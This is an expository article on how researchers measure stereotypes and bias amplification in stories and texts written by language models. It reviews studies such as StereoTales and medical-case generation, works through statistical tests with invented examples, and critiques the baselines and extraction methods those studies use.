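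Differences in quality are harder to excuse than differences in content, since no child benefits from a worse story. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard training methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, improved responses overall but widened the quality gaps between demographic groups. Training with a reward calculated over matched prompts narrowed these gaps without lowering overall quality, and in a separate test the models trained this way still adapted their answers when a user's identity was relevant.

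## Extracting character profiles and testing for associations

A language model can read each story and list each character's traits, which is useful because word counts don't show which character is strong or kind. From the hospital stories, it might record that Daniel is observant, and that Maria is comforting and looks after her brothers. With profiles from thousands of stories, a researcher can test which traits appear unusually often with which identities. As in the work of Cheng and colleagues, the researcher doesn't need to list stereotypes in advance.

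The model that reads the stories is called the extractor. Some studies let it name any trait, which catches unexpected traits but produces thousands of near-synonyms. Others give it a fixed form to fill in, with entries such as age, religion and job. These answers are easy to count, but the study can only find links between items on the form.

Le Jeune and colleagues say that *Phare* (2025), a safety test in English, French and Spanish, was the first to look for such links in freely written stories. Most of them work at Giskard, the company that produced *Phare*. *Biased Tales* (2025) and the multilingual *BIASEDTALES-ML* use a related design to compare the attributes that models give to different protagonists in children's stories.

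### Letting the extractor name the traits

In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) did not limit what the extractor could pick out. They prompted three small open models to write stories of up to ten sentences about one or two characters at one of 87 places, such as a courthouse or a yoga studio. They signalled gender through names alone, but stated race and religion outright, as in "Lily, a Buddhist". For each version of the two-character prompt, they generated 8,700 stories for gender and 10,440 each for race and religion.

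A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then turned the stories into lists of traits:

1. It listed each character's central traits, using only explicit evidence and leaving out passing actions.
2. It compared the list with the story and removed anything invented.
3. It split compound traits, so that "confident public speaker" became "confident" and "public speaker".
4. It checked the result and removed needless detail, so that playing with John after class became playing with a friend after class.

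A separate program merged traits with similar meanings, such as "engages in friendly banter" and "participates in friendly banter". Statistical tests identified the traits associated with an identity. Finally, Qwen3-32B discarded any trait that could apply only to that identity, such as "female" for women.

The researchers checked the main steps by hand, using 50 stories for the first three and 100 traits for the last.

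| Step | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Listing traits | Share of the relevant traits found | 98.6% |
| Listing traits | Share of the listed traits that were correct | 93.3% |
| Splitting traits | Share of correct decisions | 97.1% |
| Merging traits | Homogeneity (1 if no merged group mixes meanings) | 1.00 |
| Merging traits | Completeness (1 if all traits with one meaning are together) | 0.89 |
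| Discarding exclusive traits | Share of correct decisions | 98% |

These are good scores, but the researchers did the labelling themselves and give no figure for their agreement. All 50 stories came from one model, the smallest version of Llama 3.2 in the study. The merging scores are probably too high, because Pan and colleagues chose the similarity threshold that gave balanced scores, apparently on the same sample, and 50 stories contain far fewer near-synonyms than the full collection. Their published results still list "meditates" and "practices meditation" as separate traits of Buddhists.

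### A trait that is distinctive of three groups

To decide which identity a trait belongs to, Pan and colleagues calculated a distinctiveness score for each type of setting, such as healthcare or sports:

score = (stories in which group A has the trait − lowest such count among the other groups) / stories about group A

They interpret a high score as a sign that the trait is much more common in stories about group A than in stories about any other group. That would be right if the formula subtracted the highest count among the other groups, but it subtracts the lowest. The invented figures below show the difference for the trait "nostalgic", with 1,000 stories about each group.

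| Group | Nostalgic characters | Score, subtracting the lowest | Score, subtracting the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Asian | 50 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Black | 20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Middle Eastern | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A trait enters the results if its score is above zero and a chi-squared test gives a p-value below 0.05. The test checks whether the counts differ by more than chance would explain, but doesn't identify which group is responsible. Here it gives a value of about 50, which is highly significant. Nostalgia would therefore count as distinctive of white, Asian and Black characters, even though Black characters are nostalgic less often than the average of 35.

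This happens in the published results. In stories about art and leisure, "nostalgic" is among the strongest links for both white and Asian characters, and in healthcare stories, "medical professional" is among the strongest for both Asian and Middle Eastern characters. The problem disappears for gender because there is only one other group to compare against, so its count is both the lowest and the highest.

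It also inflates the totals. For the basic two-character prompt, Pan and colleagues report 2,559 associations for race and 444 for gender. Since one trait in one setting can count for up to three of the four racial groups, the 2,559 associations could come from as few as 853 trait-setting pairs.

The paper describes no correction for multiple tests, so some traits will have passed by chance. The published p-values give a rough idea of how much this matters. Traits that pass by chance alone should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, averaging about 0.025. In the single-character stories, the average was 0.024 for the 113 traits linked to men and 0.020 for the 169 linked to women, so chance could explain many of them. For the four religions, the averages were close to 0.010, which suggests more of those links are real.

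Most of the links are also weak. The average scores range from 0.0018 to 0.0070, so a typical trait appeared in two to seven more stories per thousand than it did for the group with the lowest count.

The strongest associations deserve more attention than the totals. Women in the single-character stories were often "determined", which is similar to the language of hard work that Cheng and colleagues found in stories about marked groups. In the two-character stories, women were often anxious and men supportive. Qwen3-8B portrayed Asian characters as "quiet" in stories about education and "silent" in healthcare, but "loud" in economic settings. A researcher working from a list of known stereotypes would probably have looked for "quiet" and "silent" but missed "loud".

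Other links are weak evidence of stereotyping. When a prompt states that Lily is a Buddhist, it isn't surprising that she meditates, though it may be surprising that she meditates at a stadium. The final filter can't distinguish these cases, because it discards only traits that could never apply to anyone outside the group. Each racial group was also represented by just one male and one female name, so some links may be specific to the name Zhang rather than to Asian characters in general.

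### Filling in a fixed form

*StereoTales*, which Le Jeune and colleagues released in May 2026, uses a fixed form with 19 attributes, including age, gender, religion, income and housing. Each has a short list of possible values, such as "renter", and there are 79 values in all. A prompt gives the main character one of these values and one of 36 situations, from a family dinner to robbing a grocery store. Native speakers translated everything by hand from English into nine other languages. Each of 23 models then answered every prompt once:

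79 values × 36 situations × 10 languages × 23 models = 654,120 stories

Three small models read each story of about 200 words and filled in the whole form for the protagonist. Each entry was the majority answer, or "unknown" if there was no majority or the story gave no evidence.

Every value appears in the same 36 situations, so the situations can't explain a difference between, say, farmers and nurses. The researchers also analysed each model separately, which matters because the models' casts differ. In their online summary, Le Jeune and colleagues report that about 60% of GPT-5.4's protagonists were women, while about 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men.

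### A contingency table worked by hand

A contingency table counts how often each value of one attribute occurs with each value of another. In this invented example, the prompt specifies the protagonist's job, and the extractor identified the protagonist's politics in 100 stories for each job.

| Job in the prompt | Conservative | Not conservative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 45 | 55 | 100 |
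| Nurse | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Artist | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 60 | 240 | 300 |

The analysis starts with the table as a whole and asks whether politics depends on the job. If it didn't, each job would have about 20 conservatives and 80 others. The chi-squared value adds up the squared differences from these expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = (25² + 10² + 15²)/20 + (25² + 10² + 15²)/80 ≈ 59.4

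Cramér's V converts this into a measure of strength between 0 (no connection) and 1 (a perfect one):

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1))) = √(59.4 / 300) ≈ 0.44

Here n is the number of stories and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Le Jeune and colleagues used a version corrected for small samples, which also gives 0.44 in this case. They kept a table only if V reached 0.3/√(k − 1), which is 0.3 here, and the association was statistically significant under Fisher's exact test.

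The next step looks for the cells responsible. Imagine handing out the 60 "conservative" labels at random among the 300 characters. Farmers would get 20 on average, and Fisher's test calculates how often they would get 45 or more:

p = sum over x from 45 to 60 of C(100, x) × C(200, 60 − x) / C(300, 60)

C(100, x) is the number of ways to choose x farmers out of 100. The result is less than one in a billion. Unlike the chi-squared test, this calculation remains reliable when the counts are small.

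A tiny p-value can still accompany a weak link if there are enough stories, so the researchers also required a lift of at least 2:

lift = share of farmers who are conservative / share of all characters who are conservative = 45% / 20% = 2.25

The link from farmers to conservatives passes. Le Jeune and colleagues also corrected for the number of tables they tested for each attribute and the number of cells in each table. These corrections require smaller p-values as the number of tests grows, which is meant to keep false alarms below 5% of reported links. They don't account for repeating the tests across 23 models, so a link found in only one model is less certain than one found in twenty.

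Requiring a lift of at least 2 can exclude even strong links to common traits. If 60% of a model's characters are men, then even a job held only by men has a lift of 100/60, or 1.67, which is too low to count. At that share, GPT-5 Mini's stories could hardly produce a link from any job to men. The researchers dropped the lift requirement when they compared languages. The list of harmful links then included one from business, finance and law to men in all ten languages and one from high income to men in eight. Neither is on the list that required a lift of 2.

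Rare traits have the opposite problem. The largest lift on the harmful list is 116.7, for a link from children to asexuality in a single model. Lift can't exceed the number of stories in the table divided by the number about the group. One in six of the stories written from prompts about age was about children, so a lift above six is possible only if the extractor left sexual orientation unknown for most of the children and those stories dropped out of the table. The table has at most 2,160 stories, so a lift of 116.7 means that no more than 18 of them were about children.

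### What the models linked

Pooling the languages produced 784 associations, and analysing each language separately produced 1,469. Together, the two analyses found 1,580 distinct associations. To find out which were harmful, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom. Each person was shown 50 associations and rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that each one reinforces a harmful stereotype. Each association received about eight ratings and counted as harmful if its median rating was 4 or more.

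By this standard, 118 of the 784 pooled associations (15%) were harmful. Each model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations, along with about 200 benign ones. A typical benign association was that children are students.

| The prompt specifies | The story adds | Models (of 23) | Lift | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Job in the arts | 23 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
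| Low income | Basic education | 23 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Poor health | Disability | 23 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Job in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Jewish | Job in business, finance or law | 9 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Woman | Administrative job | 3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

The two rows about Jewish characters come from different prompts. One set asked for someone in business, finance or law and left the religion open, while the other asked for a Jewish character and left the job open. A lift of 8.8 is possible even if most of the financiers weren't Jewish. If 1% of all the characters in the table were Jewish, about 9% of the financiers would be.

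Of the 118 harmful associations, 24 appeared in at least 12 models and 32 in only one. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute the overlap to shared training data, which is plausible. But all 23 models also shared the same prompts and the same three extractors, so an extractor's mistake could recur across all the models.

The number of harmful associations is a crude way to rank models because it doesn't measure how often each one occurs or how bad it is. Linking disability with poor health counts as much as linking Jews with finance. Model size made no detectable difference to the number. Models that users rate more highly had somewhat more harmful associations (rank correlation 0.48, p = 0.027), but this might be because they follow the prompt more closely and include more details about their characters. Fuller profiles have fewer unknown entries, which makes any association easier to detect.

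### What the raters saw

The raters read statistical statements, not the stories themselves. One such statement was that when income is low, "education level is basic more often than for other income level groups". The raters therefore couldn't tell whether the stories reproduced a stereotype or only mentioned it. A story about a non-binary painter who is sick of people assuming that all non-binary people are artists would strengthen the association between being non-binary and being an artist as much as any other story about a non-binary artist.

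Some classifications are also fragile because each link received about eight ratings. The link from rural life to retirement counted as harmful with a mean rating of 2.9, so a sizeable minority must have disagreed strongly. Raters placed the link from city life to having no children among the five most harmful, and the link from childhood to homelessness among the most benign. The instructions may also have influenced some answers, since they gave the link from basic education to conservative politics as an example that could be seen as harmful, and the ratings then classified it as harmful.

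The paper's appendix describes the scale as running from "not acceptable" to "fully acceptable", which would reverse the meaning of the scores. The raters' instructions match the main text, so the appendix is probably wrong.

The panel was British and about 90% white. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a single country because they expected raters from different cultures to disagree more, and they treat their count of harmful associations as a lower limit. The true number could be higher or lower, because British raters may well have overlooked stereotypes familiar to speakers of Hindi or Arabic, and may also have objected to associations that those speakers would find harmless. The panel's ratings agreed moderately with the models' own. Raters were also asked separately whether each pattern is common in real life, and a pattern could count as harmful whether or not they thought it was.

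### The same request in ten languages

The language of a prompt changes where the story's characters come from. Characters with a stated origin were South Asian in 84% of the stories written in Hindi and Latin American in 80% of those in Portuguese. In English, 37% were Latin American and 33% were North American.

The associations also varied by language. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. Models linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages that the researchers connect with developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch had especially similar sets of harmful associations. Some associations appeared in all ten languages, including one between administrative jobs and women.

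Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that prompting a model in a language amplifies bias against minorities who are prominent where people speak it, compared with the same model's output in other languages. Before running the tests, they listed the minorities for each language and predicted more harmful associations about them in that language than in others. Their detailed results are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Of the 26 tests with enough data, seven showed a significant increase, four a significant decrease and fifteen no significant difference. The increases included sub-Saharan Africans in French and Italian and Latin Americans in English. None of the eight tests about Muslims showed an increase.

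Three of the four decreases concern Christians in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and they show a limit of testing attributes in pairs. In the English stories, 46% of the Christian protagonists were Latin American, 48% were immigrants and 78% had low incomes. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that the harmful associations with Christians are mostly about poverty, schooling and origin, and that they appear with the word "Christian" because it leads the models to write about a poor Latin American immigrant. In Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, the Christian characters were mostly native-born and did not fit this profile.

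For example, suppose that 80% of a model's immigrant characters have only a basic education, compared with 20% of its native-born characters, and that religion makes no difference within either group. If half the Christian characters are immigrants, 50% of Christians will have only a basic education. If a tenth of the non-Christian characters are immigrants, 26% of non-Christians will. A table of religion and education would show a strong link, which would disappear if the researcher looked at immigrants and native-born characters separately.

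The link would still be real in one sense, because adding "Christian" to the prompt would produce more characters with little schooling. But the table can't show how one attribute leads to the other. Splitting the stories by a third attribute can help, but it quickly leaves too few stories in each group. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest statistical models that include all the attributes together.

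### What the prompt asks for

The *StereoTales* prompt instructs the model to reveal many details about the character's background and suggests thirteen kinds, including sexual orientation, religion, politics, literacy and immigration status. An ordinary request for a story about a farmer might produce no information about the farmer's politics. The *StereoTales* prompt encourages the model to specify the farmer's politics without dictating what they are.

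This makes the study efficient, since most plain 200-word stories would leave much of the form blank. The results therefore show which traits a model picks when it has to describe someone fully. They don't measure how often a user would come across those traits. Researchers could estimate that by repeating part of the study with a plain request for a story and counting how many of the associations remain.

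Le Jeune and colleagues used a further set of 3,555 prompts to compare the standard prompt with one that asked for "fairness and objectivity" and one that told the model not to "propagate or rely on stereotypes". The table shows how many associations each version produced. The first column includes only those that were significant in at least two models.

| Version | All associations | Harmful associations |
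|---|---|---|
| Standard | 393 | 94 |
| Asks for fairness | 379 | 94 |
| Forbids stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

Asking for fairness made no measurable difference, but forbidding stereotypes clearly reduced the total number of associations, by 17%. Harmful associations fell by 14%. That drop was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.118), though there were so few harmful associations that the test could easily have missed a real effect. They made up about a quarter of the total under both the standard prompt and the ban, so there is no sign that the ban reduced them proportionally more than harmless ones. The ban may simply have made the characters more varied.

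### The extraction dilemma

All these results depend on the extractors, and Le Jeune and colleagues checked the extractors' answers on only 30 stories, in English and French. The extractors agreed with the researchers on 86.5% of entries, contradicted them on 4.8%, and on the other 8.7% answered "unknown" where the researchers had an answer. For jobs and immigration status, which appear in many of the harmful associations, the extractors contradicted the researchers in four of the 30 stories. With so few stories, the true rate could be from about 4% to 31%. The published check doesn't cover the character's region of origin, which much of the language comparison relies on, or any of the other eight languages.

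A larger check would give more precise error rates, but it wouldn't settle how much an extractor should infer. Take this invented passage:

> Lorna counted her tips twice and put half of them in the envelope for her mother in Manila. Then she climbed the four flights to her room.

A cautious extractor would record almost nothing about Lorna, because the passage doesn't state her income, her job or whether she has immigrated. Yet most readers would take her for an immigrant in a badly paid service job. A more liberal extractor would record that inference, and might add that she is Catholic and cleans hotel rooms, neither of which is in the passage. If the extractor adds these details whenever a woman has family in the Philippines, the table will show a link between Filipinas and cleaning that isn't in the storytelling model's text.

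*StereoTales* instructed its extractors to rely on facts in the story, not to infer one attribute from another, and to answer "unknown" when in doubt. This caution protects the results against invented links, but it misses links that a story conveys only through indirect cues. For example, hardly any associations involve transgender characters, and Le Jeune and colleagues attribute this largely to the fact that stories seldom state whether a character is transgender.

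A cautious extractor can also distort the associations that remain. If a model treats conservative farmers as the default, its stories might state that a farmer votes for a progressive party but only hint at a conservative farmer's politics. The extractor would then record the progressive farmers and miss the conservative ones. Having three extractors vote removes occasional errors, but not an assumption that all three share, and two of the three in *StereoTales* are versions of Google's Gemini.

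Researchers can test for such assumptions by running the extractor on matched prompts. They could take a finished story, change Lorna's name, replace Manila with Dublin, and leave everything else the same. If the extractor records a cleaner in one version and an unknown job in the other, the stereotype comes from the extractor. They could also run a cautious and a liberal extractor on the same stories. If only the liberal one finds an association, a person would need to read the stories behind it to check whether the cue is in the text.

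## Baselines for calling a pattern amplification

A claim of amplification needs a reference outside the generated stories, such as an ideal of equal treatment, the population, human writing or the model's training data. *StereoTales* finds a link between finance and Jewish characters by comparing the stories only with one another, so the link doesn't establish that the stories exaggerate anything.

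### One set of nurses, three verdicts

Suppose that women make up 90% of real nurses, 97% of nurses in fiction written by humans, and 99% of nurses in a model's stories. These figures are invented, but the last is realistic. *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024) found that almost all generated stories about nurses used "she" and "her".

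The simplest measure of amplification is a difference:

difference = share in generated text − share in baseline

The alternative is to compare odds. The odds of a nurse being a woman are the number of female nurses for every male nurse, so they are 9 when 90% of nurses are women and 99 when 99% are.

odds ratio = odds in generated text / odds in baseline

A difference of 0 or an odds ratio of 1 means no amplification.

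| Baseline | Women | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal portrayal | 50% | +49 points | 99 |
| Real nurses | 90% | +9 points | 11 |
| Nurses in human fiction | 97% | +2 points | 3.1 |

Compared with human fiction, the model shows little amplification on the first scale but triples the odds on the second. The choice of baseline can even determine whether a pattern counts as amplification. If the model had made 95% of its nurses women, it would have amplified the link between nursing and women relative to the workforce but weakened it relative to fiction.

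The choice of scale also affects which stereotype looks worst. Suppose half of real accountants are women, but 60% of the model's accountants are. The difference is 10 points, slightly more than for nurses, which means that ten in every hundred accountant stories would have to change. But the odds ratio is only 1.5. It is much larger for nurses because the share who are men falls from one in ten to one in a hundred.

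Odds ratios, like Shieh and colleagues' ratios for Juan, are unstable when they depend on one or two stories. In a sample of 100 stories, two male nurses give odds of 49, one gives 99, and none gives infinity.

### Equal portrayal

An equal-split baseline requires no outside data. It assumes that identity should make no difference to who fills a role or how the text describes them. Experiments with matched prompts, such as the one with bedtime stories for daughters and sons, rely on this baseline whether or not it is stated.

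Researchers can apply the standard too literally. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) counts an occupation as equal if it has exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men. With the paper's mitigation method, Claude achieved this for 21 of 25 occupations. Tossing a fair coin for each story would give a 12–12 split only about 16% of the time, or in about four of 25 occupations, so a model with no preference would fail this test for most occupations. GPT-4 Turbo, using the same method, wrote more stories about women in 17 of the 25 occupations and more about men in none, though the paper reports a typical gender gap of only about 2% across its experiments.

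Equality is also harder to define for more than two groups. If a story's American characters were split equally among four ethnic groups, including Asian Americans, the share of Asian characters would be far higher than in the US population. Shieh and colleagues' representation ratio avoids this problem, but only by replacing the equality baseline with a population baseline.

### Population statistics

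Using a population baseline means assuming that the people in the texts should resemble a random sample of real people. This is reasonable for medical teaching cases, since students may learn from them who gets which disease.

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, asked GPT-4 to write short patient descriptions for 18 diagnoses. They ran ten prompts 100 times each per diagnosis, then compared the patients with published US figures. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 966 of the 1,000 patients were Black, including 810 Black women. Women and people of African ancestry do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 exaggerated the difference. It also introduced differences, writing substantially more cases about men for COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women at similar rates.

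Prompting did not fix the problem. Telling GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group changed little, and telling it to avoid bias led it to overrepresent women and Black patients for every disease. Black patients already made up most of the sarcoidosis cases, so a general push towards diversity was the wrong remedy there.

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* with two models that work through a problem before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They generated 36,000 cases and counted a diagnosis as seriously distorted if any racial group's share was off by more than 20 percentage points.

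| Model | Diagnoses with serious racial distortion | Median excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (published data) | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 31 points |

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning may have made matters worse. In a sample of 20 cases, the reasoning included claims that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group but no percentages. However, Docking and colleagues compared their results with the earlier GPT-4 data instead of rerunning GPT-4 alongside the new models, and 20 cases are too few to establish a cause.

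Another possible explanation challenges the population baseline itself. Each prompt asks for one patient, and a doctor who had to write a single case of sarcoidosis might sensibly choose the most typical patient. If a model does this a thousand times, a group that makes up perhaps 60% of patients appears in nearly 100% of the cases, even though each choice is reasonable. Comparing the texts with the population treats each one as a random draw, but nobody told the model to draw at random. Even if this explanation is right, students who read many such cases still get a distorted picture of who has the disease.

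The errors of later models vary in direction. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* reports that 90% of GPT-4's heart failure patients were men, compared with about half of real patients. GPT-4o still overrepresented men in 73% of the 15 conditions examined, by an average of 19 points, but overrepresented women in the other 27%, by an average of 17 points. Averaging over all the conditions would cancel out some of these errors.

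Researchers also have to choose the right population for comparison. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* compared simulated patients with the UK census, in which 49% of people are male. GPT-3.5's patients were 64.7% male, and a GPT-4 model's were 92.8% male. The choice of reference can't explain gaps this large, but it might explain a smaller one, because people who see a doctor are not a cross-section of the census population. Le Jeune and colleagues asked people which associations in *StereoTales* they believed were common, but the answers measure impressions and can't replace statistics.

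The baseline can be a difference between groups rather than a share. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The women in the résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. The baseline here is the US census, in which women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age.

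The matched names show that gender caused the age gap in the résumés. When ChatGPT chose the applicants' names itself, the men were again older, by 1.3 years. Census data suggest that the gap does not simply reflect real age differences, but this comparison is less exact than the experiment because age figures for women and men in each occupation were not available. If the women in these 54 occupations really are a little younger than the men, part of the 1.6-year gap would be accurate.

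### Telling a shift from an exaggeration

A model that makes 96% of its nurses women might be exaggerating a stereotype, or it might favour women whatever the job. van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, separated these possibilities by comparing many occupations at once:

log-odds in generated text = α + β × log-odds in the workforce

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and they are zero for a group that makes up half of an occupation. The number α measures a uniform shift towards or away from a group, and β measures exaggeration. A β above 1 pushes every occupation further towards its existing majority. The following example shows two invented models, one with β = 1.5 and no shift, and one that triples the odds of a woman in every job. For simplicity it measures the shift at 50%, whereas van der Linden and colleagues measured it at each group's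 median share.

| Women in the workforce | Women in the exaggerating model | Women in the shifting model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 4% | 25% |

The two models' results for nurses are indistinguishable, but for a male-dominated job, the first model nearly eliminates women while the second more than doubles their share.

Van der Linden and colleagues applied the method to more than a million short personal profiles written by four models, covering 41 US occupations. All four models exaggerated gender differences and usually gave an occupation a single dominant gender. For race, they found both distortions. Compared with official labour statistics, the profiles overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 percentage points and Asian workers by 12, and underrepresented white workers by 31 and Black workers by 9, with nearly all housekeepers described as Hispanic.

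The share of white workers in the profiles may not be directly comparable with the official figure. The official statistics can count one person as both white and Hispanic, but the models assigned a person several categories much less often. A housekeeper counted as both in the statistics might therefore appear only as Hispanic in the profiles, which would lower the white share even if the same people were portrayed.

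Separating shift from pattern also clarifies what happens when a model overcorrects. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. The openings averaged nearly 1,400 words. Women typically made up 65% to more than 80% of the main characters. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. Even some slightly male-dominated jobs, such as lawyer, became mostly female in the stories.

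Yet the occupations kept a familiar order from most female to most male. Chen and colleagues compared this ranking with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male each job seemed, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of occupations and −1 if they disagree on every pair. For Gemma 2 27B, tau was 0.72 with the ratings and 0.62 with the labour statistics. Tau was higher with the ratings for all ten models, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the stories follow stereotypes more closely than reality.

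The evidence for that last step is weaker than the agreement among ten models suggests. For GPT-4o, the two values were 0.57 and 0.54. The labour statistics often combine jobs that are rated separately, such as writer and author, so they can't be used to rank those jobs against each other, and this alone may make them fit less well. The ratings were also published in 2003, two decades before the labour figures. It is safer to conclude that adding women across all jobs left the relative pattern largely intact. A reader would meet more female lawyers but still find women most often in stereotypically female jobs.

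Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women comes from the later training that makes chatbots helpful and inoffensive. As evidence, they point to GPT-2 XL, an older model without that training, which gave 82% of its stories male protagonists. GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, data and age, so comparing one model before and after that training would be a better test.

### Human writing on the same task

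Fiction doesn't have to match real demographics, and some characters, such as a fox in a children's book, have no workforce statistics to compare against. Comparing a model with people who do the same task avoids this problem, but it assumes that the people are a fair sample of writers and received the same instructions. It also treats human habits as the standard, so a model can pass even if its writing is thoroughly stereotypical.

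A University of Washington team used this baseline in *Neutrality Bites*, presented in June 2026. The researchers gave six models the beginning of a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit) and the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store), and collected 23,800 stories. A program identified the pronouns that referred to the animal. They compared the models' stories with 1,327 stories by people who answered a survey by *The Pudding*, a data journalism site.

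The first three columns of figures below are published. The last is calculated from them and leaves out the stories that gave the animal no gender, either by calling it "it" or by repeating "the bear".

| Author | No gender | Male | Female | Male share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
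| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Average of the models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |

Male animals are about as common in the average model's stories (40.6%) as in people's (39.8%), but female animals are almost absent from the models' stories, so counting only males would miss the difference. Only eight of the models' 3,400 bear stories had a female bear, while 11.2% of people's bears were female. Mistral Medium has fewer male animals than people do but still has the worst result in the last column, because only nine of its 4,200 stories had a female animal, all of them cats. OLMo 3 rarely assigns a gender, but when it does, the share of males is close to the human share.

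The researchers suspect that developers encourage neutral wording to avoid bias, though they could only observe the models from outside. They argue that this wording erases women because it replaces female characters much more than male ones. The argument is convincing for Mistral Medium but less so for OLMo 3, whose neutral wording made both female and male characters less common.

The comparison between people and models was imperfect. People wrote only about the river, where the models were less extreme than elsewhere. In the models' river stories, 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% were female. In those stories, the models' odds of making a gendered animal male were about four times the human odds, compared with about six times across all four destinations. The paper's headline figure, that models were six times less likely to write a female animal, also falls to about five times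 when only river stories are counted. The people were also readers of one website and its social media, who may think about gender more than most.

Published books give a different human baseline. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, had earlier examined 300 popular children's books. Most common animals in them were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time, but cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. In the survey, every animal was more often male than female. A model that made 60% of its gendered cats male would amplify the male bias relative to the books, but not relative to the survey, where about 66% of gendered cats were male. The books represent what children already read, but the survey is the closer match for a model's first draft,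 because people answered the same prompt and their answers had not passed through editors and buyers.

A model can be less stereotypical than people in one respect and more so in another. *Experimental Narratives* (Beguš, 2023) compares 250 stories collected from American crowd workers in 2019 with 80 generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. Each continued a prompt about someone who creates an artificial human and someone who falls in love with it, a plot that goes back to the myth of Pygmalion. Women were the creators in 25% of the GPT stories and 10% of the human ones. Same-sex relationships appeared in 12.5% of the GPT stories, all of them by GPT-4, and 7.3% of the human ones.

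The descriptions did not follow this trend. The GPT stories described female and male artificial humans as intelligent equally often (21 times each), but described the female ones as beautiful 19 times and the male ones three times. In the human-written stories, Beguš found little difference between the words used for female and male artificial humans beyond "beautiful" and "handsome". A researcher who measured only which roles went to each gender would conclude that the models had reduced the stereotype, and would miss the greater emphasis on female beauty.

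The GPT sample is small. It also has more female creations than male ones, so the raw counts of beauty exaggerate the gap somewhat. Some of the stories were not independent, because Beguš generated the first ten for each prompt in the same browser window, and one story picked up characters from the previous one. The human writers were 56% male. They wrote four years earlier, so changing attitudes could explain part of the difference in roles.

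For factual genres, researchers can use professional writing as the baseline or, for summaries, the source document. *Bias of AI-generated content* compared generated news with articles from *The New York Times* and Reuters. ChatGPT's share of male or female words differed from the original article's by 15 points on average. This score measures distance from human writing without regard to direction, so correcting a stereotype can raise it just as amplifying one can.

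### Training data

The baseline of training data addresses a narrower question: whether the model strengthens the patterns it learned from. The term "bias amplification" became established in this sense, in research on images. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied programs that label what people in photographs are doing. They defined the bias of an activity towards women as

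bias = images of women doing it / images of women or men doing it

and amplification as the bias in the program's labels minus the bias in the training images. They averaged this over the activities, each time using the gender that was in the majority in the training images.

Women were about 67% of the cooks in the training images but 84% of the cooks in the program's labels for new photographs. Amplification averaged 5.0 points for activities and 3.6 points for objects in a second dataset. For activities that were already at least 70% male or female, it averaged 7.2 points. But only 46% of the activities showed any amplification.

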